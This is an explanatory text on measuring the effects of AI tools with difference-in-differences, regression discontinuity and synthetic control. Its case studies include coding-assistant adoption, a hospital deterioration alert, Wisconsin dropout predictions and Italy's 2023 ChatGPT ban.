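In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order reached everyone at once, so nobody can separate its effect from that of other changes across the company. But developers began using the AI tools at different times, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses those differences to estimate the effect of adopting the tools. The data cover 802 developers, of whom 564 were active for long enough to include in the estimates. Adopters were compared with 113 developers who had no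 recorded use of the tools and with others who had not yet started.

Developers chose their own starting dates, and early adopters had been far more productive than the rest even before they used AI. The estimated gain depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Increase in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| Standard regression with one company-wide shift after the order | 42% |
| Standard regression with a separate shift for every month | 22% |
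| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 18% (not significant) |
| Borusyak and colleagues | 14% (significant only at the 10% level) |

The two regressions probably overstate the gain. They count a developer as an AI user only in months with recorded use, so a month spent mostly on holiday, with little code written, counts as a month without AI and makes AI look more productive. He and his colleagues think the last two methods understate the gain, because these treat a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as an effect of the period rather than of AI. That is a mistake only if AI was also helping the supposed non-users, who are meant to show what would have happened to the others without it. There is some evidence that it was, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made, and AI reviewers checked most pull requests after the order, whoever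 wrote them.

Before adoption, adopters' output had moved roughly in line with their colleagues'. This does not rule out the most worrying possibility, that people start using AI when they begin a large coding project and would have written more code that month anyway. The researchers also tested whether AI users pulled further ahead when a new model came out, and repeated the test with an invented release date as a placebo. The estimated extra gain was 17% after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% after the invented release in August 2025. Neither estimate was statistically significant, so the test could not show that the new model helped.

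He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 46% for April 2026, from a model in which the gain grows with the amount of code that AI has written for a developer. They acknowledge that productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so some of this growth may arise because higher productivity leads to more AI use. AI very likely raised output at this company, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest gain to a large one.

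Assigning teams' starting dates by lottery would have narrowed that range. The company had no limit on licences, so the evaluation would have been the only reason to make anyone wait. If the true gain was around 15%, each developer who waited three months would have produced about ten fewer pull requests. That loss matters to a company in a hurry to double its output, but it matters much less than knowing whether the tools add 15% or 45%.

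### Branches that read a memo differently

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. Many people padded their numbers. Among those who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200, and 31% of all queries were repeated, personal or otherwise unrelated to work. In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target to 100 in an informal memo, which some branches treated as a new rule while others waited for written instructions. Of 42 branches, 19 switched in July and 8 later in the year, while 15 kept the old target through December.

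The study therefore measures the effect of a lower target, not of AI itself. The comparison group was employees in branches that still required 200 queries. Lowering the target cut usage by 29 queries per employee a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by an estimated 3, with a margin of error from about 12 fewer to 6 more. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

Local personnel teams decided when to switch, and their reasons may be related to the results. A team that acts quickly on a vague memo may manage its staff better in other ways, and one whose branch had a busy sales season ahead may have been especially glad to drop the extra queries. Gong and colleagues found no significant differences between branches that switched and those that did not, but with 42 branches, only large differences would be significant. Employees in branches that switched had averaged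 88 queries a month beforehand, compared with 67 in the others. Usage and sales had followed similar trends before the switch, but most of the switching branches had only four months of earlier data, during which employees were still starting to use the assistant.

The researchers also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times. The real dates gave a much larger effect than almost any shuffled set, so a fluke is unlikely. The test does not show that the order of switching was unrelated to sales, because shuffling destroys any link between a branch's characteristics and its date. The sales result needs the most caution because it comes from only eight branches.

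Headquarters could have randomised the phase-in just by drawing lots and sending a clearer memo that gave each branch a firm date. Some employees would have kept the higher target for a few extra months, but that happened in 15 branches anyway.

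## Regression discontinuity: using a cut-off that decides access

The designs described so far mostly compare people who have a system with people who are still waiting for it. But some AI systems never go to everyone, because a rule limits them to cases on one side of a cut-off. A hospital may send an alert only when a patient's risk score passes a threshold, or a company may give free licences only to its most active users. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the design in 1960 to study how a merit award affected American students who had scored just high enough on a test to win one.

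### The jump at the cut-off

Suppose a health service gives AI-monitored home care to every patient with a risk score of 70 or more. The table shows invented figures for the share of patients who need emergency hospital care within six months.

| Risk score | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitoring | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
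| Emergency care | 26% | 27% | 28% | 29% | 24% | 25% | 26% | 27% |

The average rate is 28.5% for patients with scores of 68 to 69 and 24.5% for patients with scores of 70 to 71. This difference of 4 percentage points understates the effect of monitoring, because patients with higher scores are sicker. The rate rises by one percentage point with each additional point of the score, so patients at 70 to 71 would have had a rate of about 30.5% without monitoring. Monitoring therefore reduces the rate by about 6 percentage points.

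Analysts make this correction by fitting one line to the cases below the cut-off and another to the cases above it. Here the line for unmonitored patients reaches 30% at a score of 70, and the line for monitored patients starts at 24%. The effect is the jump from one to the other. If $m(s)$ is the average outcome of cases with score $s$, $c$ is the cut-off and $h$ is a distance from it, the jump is

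$$\text{jump} = \lim_{h \to 0^+} m(c+h) \;-\; \lim_{h \to 0^+} m(c-h)$$

The first term is the average outcome as the score approaches the cut-off from above, and the second is the average as it approaches from below. The jump equals the effect of the system if the average outcome would have changed smoothly with the score without the system. This assumption is often easier to believe than parallel trends, because a patient who scores 70 is hardly different from one who scores 69.

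The bandwidth is how far from the cut-off a case can be and still be included in the analysis. Local linear regression fits straight lines only to cases within that distance. Widening the bandwidth adds cases and makes the result more precise, but straight lines may then fit badly. If risk is flat up to a score of 60 and rises steeply after that, including patients at 40 makes the line for unmonitored patients too shallow. It might reach only 27% at the cut-off instead of 30%, which would halve the estimated benefit. Analysts therefore usually give more weight to closer cases and repeat the analysis with several bandwidths.

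In a sharp design, everyone above the cut-off gets the system and nobody below it does, while in a fuzzy design, crossing the cut-off only makes getting it more likely. Suppose some patients above 70 decline monitoring and doctors arrange it for some below, so that its use jumps from 10% to 60% at the cut-off. If emergencies fall by 3 percentage points there, we divide that fall by the jump in use, as we do to correct for leakage in a phase-in. This gives a reduction of 3 / 0.5, or 6 percentage points, for patients whose monitoring depended on the cut-off.

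The result helps the service decide whether to lower the cut-off to 68 or raise it to 72. It does not show what monitoring does for patients at 95, because all of them are monitored, and extending the line for unmonitored patients by 25 points would be a guess. Patients at 95 may benefit more, since they have more emergencies to prevent, or less, if they are too ill for early warning to help.

A classic public policy example uses the 65th birthday, when most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. *Does Medicare Save Lives?* (Card, Dobkin and Maestas, 2009) studied severely ill patients admitted through emergency departments. The share who died within a week was nearly 1 percentage point lower just after 65 than just before, a reduction of about 20%. People with insurance might go to hospital with milder illnesses, which would lower the death rate without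 saving anyone. The study therefore included only conditions with similar daily admission rates at weekends and on weekdays, because people cannot easily put off treatment for them.

### Scores that people or alerts can change

Staff can sometimes change a risk score, whereas nobody can change their date of birth to qualify for Medicare. A nurse who is worried about a patient who scores 69 may retake the patient's blood pressure until the score reaches 70. The group just above the cut-off would then contain extra patients with problems that the score doesn't reflect, and monitoring would look less useful than it is.

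Such manipulation usually leaves too few cases just below the cut-off and too many just above. If 400 patients score 68 and 400 score 71, but 310 score 69 and 490 score 70, someone is probably moving patients across the cut-off. In 2008, the economist Justin McCrary devised a formal test for this kind of jump. Analysts also check whether traits that the system cannot affect, such as age, jump at the cut-off. They check whether anything else starts there too. If a score of 70 also entitles patients to a weekly visit from a nurse, the design measures the combined effect of the system and the visits.

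Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) ran these checks on an alert at Stanford Hospital (*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*). A model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. When the score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor received an alert to meet and go through a checklist.

Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the cut-off. For patients at the cut-off, the alert reduced the share who had a cardiac arrest or needed a rapid response team or intensive care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The researchers found no sign of bunching. As a placebo test, they repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the hospital had calculated but not shown to staff, and found no significant jump.

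The alert probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. With bandwidths above 9 points, the confidence interval included zero. The estimate for deaths was close to zero, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more.

Using each patient's highest score creates another problem, because an alert can change later scores. For example, a patient who first scores 66 might have reached 80 without the alert. If the alert leads to better care and the score then falls, the patient's highest score remains 66. A patient whose highest score is 64 was never heading for 80, because no alert would have stopped the score from rising. The group just above the cut-off therefore includes sicker patients than the group just below, even though nobody manipulated the scores.

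*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) calculates how large this error can be in a simple model where a hospital scores each patient twice. In the model, the alert reduces risk by 4 percentage points. If the alert lowers the second score by a quarter of the scale's range, the estimated reduction is 2 points. If it lowers the score by half the range, the alert appears to increase risk by 1 point. Adding patients or narrowing the bandwidth does not remove the error.

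Hait did not reanalyse the Stanford data, where the error may be small. Gallo and colleagues found that patients reached their highest score almost immediately after first scoring 65 or more, so alerts had little time to change it. They also argue that lower scores after an alert would make its benefit look smaller, which agrees with Hait's model. But an alert can also raise later scores, for example if staff take more measurements and find more problems. If alerts raise some scores and lower others, the number of patients may not jump at the cut-off even though the estimate is wrong.

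The first score is a safer choice because the hospital records it before any alert. Some patients who start below the cut-off will cross it later, so the design is fuzzy. In Hait's model, this design recovers the correct 4 points, provided early and late alerts work equally well. Hospitals can make this analysis possible by storing every score with its time.

Models that keep learning add another complication, because treating one patient can change the data that determine the next patient's score. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a version of regression discontinuity for such models.

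### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin introduced a system that calculates each pupil's probability of finishing high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about the pupil, such as test scores, attendance and family income, and then labels the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. School staff can look up the labels online. The state's education department recommends, but does not require, that they attend to high-risk pupils first.

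Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, first checked whether the predictions were accurate. Among about 215,000 pupils, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The predicted probabilities of graduating were generally too low, but pupils with higher ones graduated more often. The error was larger for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the predicted probability was around 0.35 for White pupils and around 0.6 for others, so a school that prioritised pupils with the lowest predictions would have helped the White pupils first.

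Accuracy does not show that the system helped anyone, because it could predict perfectly which pupils would graduate even if schools did nothing with the labels. If schools did help high-risk pupils, more of those pupils would graduate and the warnings would look less accurate.

Perdomo and colleagues used the system's thresholds to measure the benefit. The system puts a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each pupil's probability. A pupil is high-risk if the upper figure is below 0.785, low-risk if the lower figure is above 0.785, and moderate-risk otherwise. A pupil with a probability of 0.754 is therefore typically high-risk and one with 0.756 moderate-risk, though the two pupils are practically the same.

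The researchers used pupils within 0.01 of each threshold, in districts that had logged on to the system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Pupils | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Pupils on either side of the cut-off had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no bunching around it. Perdomo and colleagues also describe the results as insensitive to the bandwidth. The conclusion didn't depend on it, since every interval included zero, but doubling the bandwidth cut the estimated effect of the high-risk label from 4.8 points to 2.4. The study can't distinguish between no effect and an effect of 5 points, which would be very valuable. Five points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at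 the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

Even a precise result would have shown only the effect of the high-risk label on pupils near the threshold, not whether Wisconsin should have the system. Staff could see the probabilities as well as the labels. A counsellor who read 0.754 and 0.756 as equally worrying would help both pupils, and there would be no jump in results at the threshold even if the system had helped them both. A school with time for only 20 pupils might give those with the high-risk label help that would otherwise have gone to those just above the threshold. The result would then show a benefit even if the total number of graduates stayed the same. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the warnings, so researchers can't tell how common either case was.

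Comparing schools with and without a warning system avoids both problems. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial that made this comparison in 73 schools across three Midwestern states. After a year, the warning systems had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. The trial was too short to measure graduation.

Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then took the 11% of pupils whom each model ranked as most at risk. In the group the full model chose, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the other group. Both groups needed help, so the researchers argue that extra support would produce about as many additional graduates in either. This assumes that support works equally well for both groups, which nobody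 has tested. Choosing by school also misses struggling pupils in good schools, though the researchers expect those schools to have more time for them.

### Cut-offs for coding tools

When GitHub put its coding assistant Copilot on general sale in June 2022, it gave free access to leading open-source developers who ranked above a threshold on an internal list. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used that threshold to study 187,489 developers over two years. GitHub kept the ranking to itself, so developers would have found it hard to manipulate. Developers with free access spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on managing projects, and they worked more on their own.

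But developers below the threshold could still buy Copilot, so the design compares free access with having to pay. The share of coding can also rise because developers do less management, even if they write no more code. The changes were bigger for less able developers within this leading group, so they may be different for ordinary developers.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) measures the effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a setting where no cut-off decided who used it. The agent adds a note to the code it helps write, so the researchers could tell when each of 5,346 GitHub developers first used it. Using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, they compared developers who started between April and September 2025 with developers who had not started yet but did so by January 2026. In the month of first use, developers worked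 in 2.5 more programming languages than they otherwise would have; their earlier average was 0.9. The gain fell to 1.2 a month later and 0.7 the month after that.

The agent's own output explains only part of this. When Quispe and Xu excluded all code that Claude had helped write, the first month's gain was still 1.7 languages. They also repeated the analysis with a false starting date for each developer, a year before the real one, and found no effect.

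More seriously, someone may install Claude Code because they have decided to build an app in an unfamiliar language, in which case the new project would lead to both the use of the tool and the use of the new language. Developers were already unusually active in the month before their first recorded use, which fits this explanation, although some may have been using the tool before it left a visible trace. Repeating the analysis with an invented adoption date a year earlier can't rule this explanation out, because the project and the tool would arrive together. Quispe and Xu therefore describe their results as associations. They suggest that eligibility cut-offs for subscriptions, or releasing the free version region by region, would permit a stronger causal claim.

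Suppose Anthropic gave free access to everyone who had made at least 100 public contributions in the previous year. Developers with 99 and 101 contributions should be equally likely to be starting a project in a new language, so a jump at 100 in the number of languages developers use would be an effect of the offer. If Anthropic counted only contributions made before it announced the rule, nobody could make extra ones to qualify.

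### Sample size and a lottery near the cut-off

Regression discontinuity needs more cases than a randomised trial, partly because it uses only those near the cut-off. The Wisconsin estimate for the high-risk label uses fewer than 1% of the pupils in the data. Each case used also provides less information than it would in a trial, because everyone above the cut-off has both a higher score and the system, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

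The size of this second loss is easy to calculate when scores spread evenly from −1 to 1 around a cut-off at 0 and the outcome follows a straight line on each side. Let $z$ be 1 for cases with the system and −1 for the others. The share of the variation in $z$ that the score $x$ explains is

$$\frac{(E[zx])^2}{E[z^2]\,E[x^2]} = \frac{(1/2)^2}{1 \times 1/3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Only the remaining quarter helps in estimating the system's effect, so the design needs four times as many cases as a trial that sets $z$ at random. By this reckoning, the 1,888 Wisconsin pupils provided about as much information as 470 in a lottery.

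An organisation can recover some of the lost precision with a tie-breaker design, which gives the system to everyone well above the cut-off, to nobody well below it, and by lottery to some of those in between. Owen and Varian show in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) that precision rises steadily with the share of cases in the lottery. If that share is $\Delta$, the information per case relative to a full trial is $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}(1-\Delta^2)^2$ under the same assumptions.

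| Share of cases in the lottery | Cases needed, relative to a full trial |
|---|---|
| None (regression discontinuity) | 4.0 times |
| Middle 20% | 3.2 times |
| Middle 50% | 1.7 times |
| All (randomised trial) | 1 |

A small lottery only slightly reduces the number of cases a study needs if straight lines fit the data over the whole range. Its greater advantage is that researchers can compare winners and losers directly, without assuming that the lines fit. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, find that wider lotteries improve precision even without the straight-line assumption.

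In Wisconsin, the department could have assigned the high-risk label by lottery among the same 1,888 pupils. An estimate of 4.8 points would then have had a confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 8.2, which excludes zero. The pupils' predicted chances of graduating differed by about 2 percentage points at most, less than the system's margin of error, so the department had little reason to label one pupil rather than another. Governments that plan cut-offs with evaluation in mind, as British guidance recommends, could include such a lottery from the start.

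In the 1990s, Kentucky's unemployment office used a statistical model to predict which claimants would use up their benefits, and required those with high scores to attend job-search services. When there were too few places for everyone with the same score, staff chose among them by lottery. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, found that the requirement shortened claims by about 2.2 weeks and raised later earnings by more than $1,000. Much of the effect came from people who stopped claiming early, apparently to avoid the services.

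The drawback is that some people above the usual cut-off go without the system so that others below it can have it. Owen and Varian treat this as a trade-off, because researchers learn more from a wider lottery but less of the help goes to the people with the highest scores. A health service might accept a lottery for patients who score between 65 and 75, which would measure the effect of monitoring across that range. It would have to leave some of its sickest patients unmonitored to learn about the effect on those who score 95.

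## Synthetic control: when only one or a few places change

Lotteries and cut-offs need many cases within one organisation. If Monaco gives every public employee an assistant at the same time, any comparison has to come from abroad, and no other country is quite like Monaco. A synthetic control combines several untreated places into a weighted average that matches the treated place before the change. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal used one in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy, comparing it with a weighted average of two other Spanish regions.

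### Finding the weights

In this invented example, three cities record how many benefit claims each official closes per month, and city A gets an AI tool in month 4.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 90 | 91 | 95 | **103** |
| City B | 80 | 84 | 92 | 96 |
| City C | 120 | 112 | 104 | 100 |
| ¾ of B + ¼ of C | 90 | 91 | 95 | 97 |

The mixture in the last row matches A exactly until the tool arrives, although neither B nor C resembles A on its own. In month 4 the mixture is at 97 and A is at 103, so the estimated effect is 6 claims. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of B and C would give 8, because that average stayed at 98 while A rose by 8. But before the tool arrived, A was rising while the average was falling, so their trends were not parallel.

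Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, set out the general method. Call the treated place 1, and number the places in the donor pool, meaning the untreated places available for the mixture, from 2 to $J+1$. Let $X_{jm}$ be the value of characteristic $m$ in place $j$, which can be an earlier outcome or a trait such as average income. The weights $w_j$ solve

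$$\min_{w}\ \sum_m a_m\Big(X_{1m}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_jX_{jm}\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j=1$$

The numbers $a_m$ set how much a mismatch on each characteristic counts. Researchers can choose them so that the mixture reproduces the treated place's earlier outcomes as closely as possible. If $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in place $j$ and period $t$, the estimated effect in each period after the change is

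$$Y_{1t}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_jY_{jt}$$

The two conditions on the weights keep the mixture within the range of real places. If A had closed 130 claims in month 1, no weighted average of B's 80 and C's 120 could have matched it. An analyst could still reach 130 by taking 1.25 times C and subtracting a quarter of B, but that would be a guess about a kind of city outside the range of the comparison cities.

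A simple model shows why it helps to match a long record:

$$Y_{jt}(0)=\delta_t+\lambda_t\mu_j+\varepsilon_{jt}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a change common to all places, $\mu_j$ is a hidden trait of place $j$, such as the share of its officials who are close to retirement, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is chance variation. The trait's influence, $\lambda_t$, can vary over time. All places would have parallel trends if it were constant, but when it varies, difference-in-differences can give a wrong estimate. A mixture that matches the treated place over many periods probably has a similar $\mu$ and should keep matching it. Over a short record, a mixture can match by reproducing chance fluctuations, and the match then breaks down even if the system has no effect. The three months in the example would be far too few.

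### California's tobacco programme

In November 1988, Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Abadie and colleagues estimated its effect from cigarette sales between 1970 and 2000. The rest of the country was a poor comparison, because sales there had started falling later and had fallen more slowly.

The researchers' donor pool excluded four states with large tobacco programmes of their own, seven that raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia. That left 38 states. The best match for California was 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut, with nothing from the other 33.

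| Packs sold per person | California | Synthetic California | Average of the 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

The researchers chose the weights using these three years, but the two series also stayed close in the years between, then separated after 1988. From 1989 to 2000, Californians bought almost 20 fewer packs a year than the mixture implied, a fall of about 25%, and by 2000 the gap had reached 26 packs.

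An earlier study, which compared California with the rest of the country, put the fall in 1997 at about 14 packs, while synthetic control gives 24. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to states such as Massachusetts and Florida, which had copied California's policy but were still included in the earlier comparison. A study of one city's AI system would have the same problem if cities in its donor pool were buying similar systems.

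The sales figures come from tax records, so a rise in smuggling would look like a fall in smoking. Abadie and colleagues argue that smuggling would have had to increase enormously to explain the gap. They also note that anti-smoking attitudes may have spread from California to other states, in which case the true effect was larger than the estimate.

The uncertainty is whether the mixture would have kept matching California without the programme. An ordinary margin of error would be of little use here, because it measures sampling error and the tax records cover all legal sales. The researchers therefore ran placebo tests. For each of the 38 donor states, they pretended that the state had introduced the programme in 1988, built a synthetic control for it from the other states, and measured the gap between the two afterwards.

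Some states can't be matched by any mixture of the others. New Hampshire, for example, had the highest sales in the donor pool every year before 1989, so a large gap there after 1988 is not evidence of an effect. To allow for this, Abadie and colleagues divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of any state. If one of the 39 states were picked at random, the probability of getting a ratio as high as California's would be 1 in 39, or 0.026.

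The 0.026 shows that a gap like California's is unusual among states that did nothing. It is not a p-value in the sense used for randomized experiments, because California was not chosen at random. The test also needs a fairly large donor pool, because with four donors the lowest probability it can give is 1 in 5.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the ban cut the output of Italian software developers by around 50% for two working days.

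They had compared about 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France, using difference-in-differences. The 50% refers to software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that share in Italy by 1.2 percentage points. Over the next three working days there was no clear difference.

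This is weak evidence of a collapse in output. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10% to a fall of roughly 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four measures of activity, for users with and without an organisation, in two periods after the ban. Of those 16 estimates, only this one was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

Their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), no longer reports the fall. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain to the comparison, and reports no significant change in overall output over four working days. The share of Italians who closed an issue (a reported bug or a request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. People with newer accounts became 8% or 9% more likely to produce something on a given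 day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The increase in accepted changes is by far the clearest of these results after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down less experienced programmers, or that it had been distracting them.

*Beyond Code* (2025) also uses difference-in-differences and estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The three estimates use different measures and samples, but they share a weakness with the Change.org study. Only one country lost ChatGPT, so any other event there that week would look like an effect of the ban. For example, Good Friday fell on 7 April, and Italians may slow down their work before Easter differently from Austrians. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern in the week before Easter 2022, which makes that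 explanation less likely. They could also have run placebo tests across countries. If releases often drop by half for two days in one European country or another, the Italian fall was not unusual.

Kreitmeir and Raschky did use synthetic control in both versions, but to test whether Italians got round the ban. The donor pool was the other EU countries for which they had data. They used a generalised form of the method that estimates hidden factors like $\lambda_t$ and $\mu_j$ directly, instead of searching for non-negative weights. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than predicted on Google's index of search interest. The average gap over the working week was about 21 points. These points are not percentages of all Italian searches.

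Searches show only that people were interested, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 10%, while use of the ordinary ones hardly changed. These figures cover all Italian internet users, so they do not show how many developers kept using ChatGPT.

If a third of the affected developers got round the ban at once, a measured fall of 8.7% would imply a fall of about 13% for those who lost ChatGPT. Developers could also still use GitHub Copilot. The ban was therefore a partial loss of one chatbot, for people who had been using it for four months at most, so it is a poor guide to what AI contributes to programming now.

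### When every customer gets the upgrade at once

Italy's neighbours could serve as a donor pool because they kept ChatGPT. If an AI company replaces a model for all its customers on the same day, the donor pool is empty and synthetic control cannot be used. An analyst can then only compare outcomes before and after the change, and that comparison would also pick up the effects of anything else that changed at the time, such as a redesigned menu or the end of the school holidays.

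A freeCodeCamp programming tutorial describes this problem and works through a solution on simulated data, in which 25 customer workspaces get a new model in week 20 and another 25 stay on the old one until at least week 30. The solution therefore depends on a staggered upgrade, which a global release doesn't have.

The simulation is still a useful test of the method because its author set the true effect at 5 percentage points. Synthetic control estimated 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval that started at 5.1, just above the true effect. None of the 25 placebo tests produced a gap as large, which is good evidence that the upgrade had some effect but does not show that the estimate is two-thirds too high. Each workspace had only about 19 users a week, and the weights had to match just 20 weeks, so the mixture probably reproduced a lot of noise. A plain before-and-after comparison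 came closer by luck, at 5.15 points.

Without a staggered upgrade, an analyst might compare heavy users of the product with light users, who also have the new model. Suppose the model saves one minute per query, and heavy users send 20 queries a week while light users send 5. Heavy users save 20 minutes a week and light users save 5, so the comparison shows a difference of 15 minutes. The analyst can recover the saving of one minute per query by dividing the 15 minutes by the 15 extra queries, but this assumes that every query saves the same amount of time.

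That assumption can easily fail. If light users keep their few queries for the hardest tasks, they might gain 15 minutes a week from the upgrade. The difference between the groups would then be only 5 minutes, and the same calculation would give a saving of about 7 minutes for heavy users instead of 20. The analyst must also assume parallel trends, although heavy users are probably quicker to try other new tools too. People have to be sorted by their pre-release use, because a better model can turn light users into heavy ones.

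Countries where the product is unavailable also make poor comparisons. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, ChatGPT was inaccessible in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. A mixture of those countries is unlikely to match the Netherlands, and many people in them use other AI systems. A provider can avoid the problem by upgrading some regions a few weeks after the rest or by keeping a small random holdout on the old model.

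### Choosing the first regions

In all these cases, researchers had to accept whichever place had changed. Someone still planning a rollout can choose the first regions so that the others make a good comparison. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (Abadie and Zhao, 2021) gives a method for choosing them. Its example is a ride-hailing company that wants to test higher pay for drivers. If the company paid only some drivers in a city more, they would work longer hours and take trips from the other drivers. It therefore has to change pay for a whole city at a time, and can afford to do so in only a few cities.

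A lottery would be fair to every city in advance, but it might pick one that is unlike all the others. The resulting error would average out over many lotteries, which is little comfort to a company that holds only one. Abadie and Zhao instead choose two mixtures at once, one of pilot regions with weights $u_j$ and one of comparison regions with weights $w_j$, so that both resemble the whole country:

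$$\min_{u,\,w}\ \Big\|\bar X-\sum_j u_jX_j\Big\|^2+\Big\|\bar X-\sum_j w_jX_j\Big\|^2$$

$X_j$ lists the characteristics and past outcomes of region $j$, and $\bar X$ is the national average. Each set of weights is non-negative and sums to one, no region can be in both mixtures, and the planner can cap the number of pilots. The estimated effect is the difference in outcomes between the two mixtures after the pilots start. Another version matches the comparison regions to the pilots instead of the country, which is better for measuring the effect in the pilot regions.

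Abadie and Zhao compared their method with a lottery in 1,000 simulations of 15 regions. The average true effect ranged from 2 to 13 units across periods.

| Maximum number of pilot regions | Average error with a lottery | Average error with chosen regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 3.83 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 2.87 | 0.94 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to lotteries. After each lottery, Abadie and Zhao subtracted the average outcome of the other regions from that of the pilots, ignoring past differences that any competent analyst would adjust for. The simulated data also followed the kind of model that synthetic control assumes. In a separate set of simulations, where outcomes did not depend linearly on regional traits, using synthetic control to choose a single pilot region overstated the effect by about 2.4 units on average, a systematic error that a lottery does not have.

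Now take a ministry with five regions of equal size, where each official closes the following number of claims a month.

| North | East | South | West | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 140 |

If the ministry picks one pilot region at random, it has a 2 in 5 chance of getting North or Capital, and no mixture of the other regions can match either one. If it chooses South, the pilot region's figure equals the national average of 100, and an equal mixture of East and West also gives 100. In practice the ministry would match several years of monthly figures rather than a single number.

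A lottery among only five regions also gives a much less reliable test than usual of whether a result could be due to chance. If the AI system had no effect, the most extreme possible result would still have a probability of 1 in 5 with one pilot region, or 1 in 10 with two. Placebo tests across regions would not suit deliberately chosen pilots either, because the tests rely on random selection.

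Abadie and Zhao use "blank periods" instead. Suppose the ministry has 25 months of records, chooses the weights from the first 20, and sets aside the last 5. It then runs the pilot for 5 months. This gives it 10 months that it did not use to choose the weights, each with a gap between the two mixtures. There are 252 ways to pick 5 months out of 10. If the pilot months have the 5 largest gaps, the p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. The test assumes that without the AI system, the gaps in the pilot months would have been like those in the months set aside. A reorganisation of one region during the pilot would break that assumption.

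A planner with five regions should therefore choose the pilots deliberately if only one or two regions can start, the regions differ a lot, and all of them have long, consistent records. If the records are short or the ministry recently changed how it counts claims, the weights would mostly fit noise, so a lottery is better because it at least prevents favouritism. A lottery is also better if the ministry can switch on the system office by office, because several hundred offices give a far stronger test than five regions.

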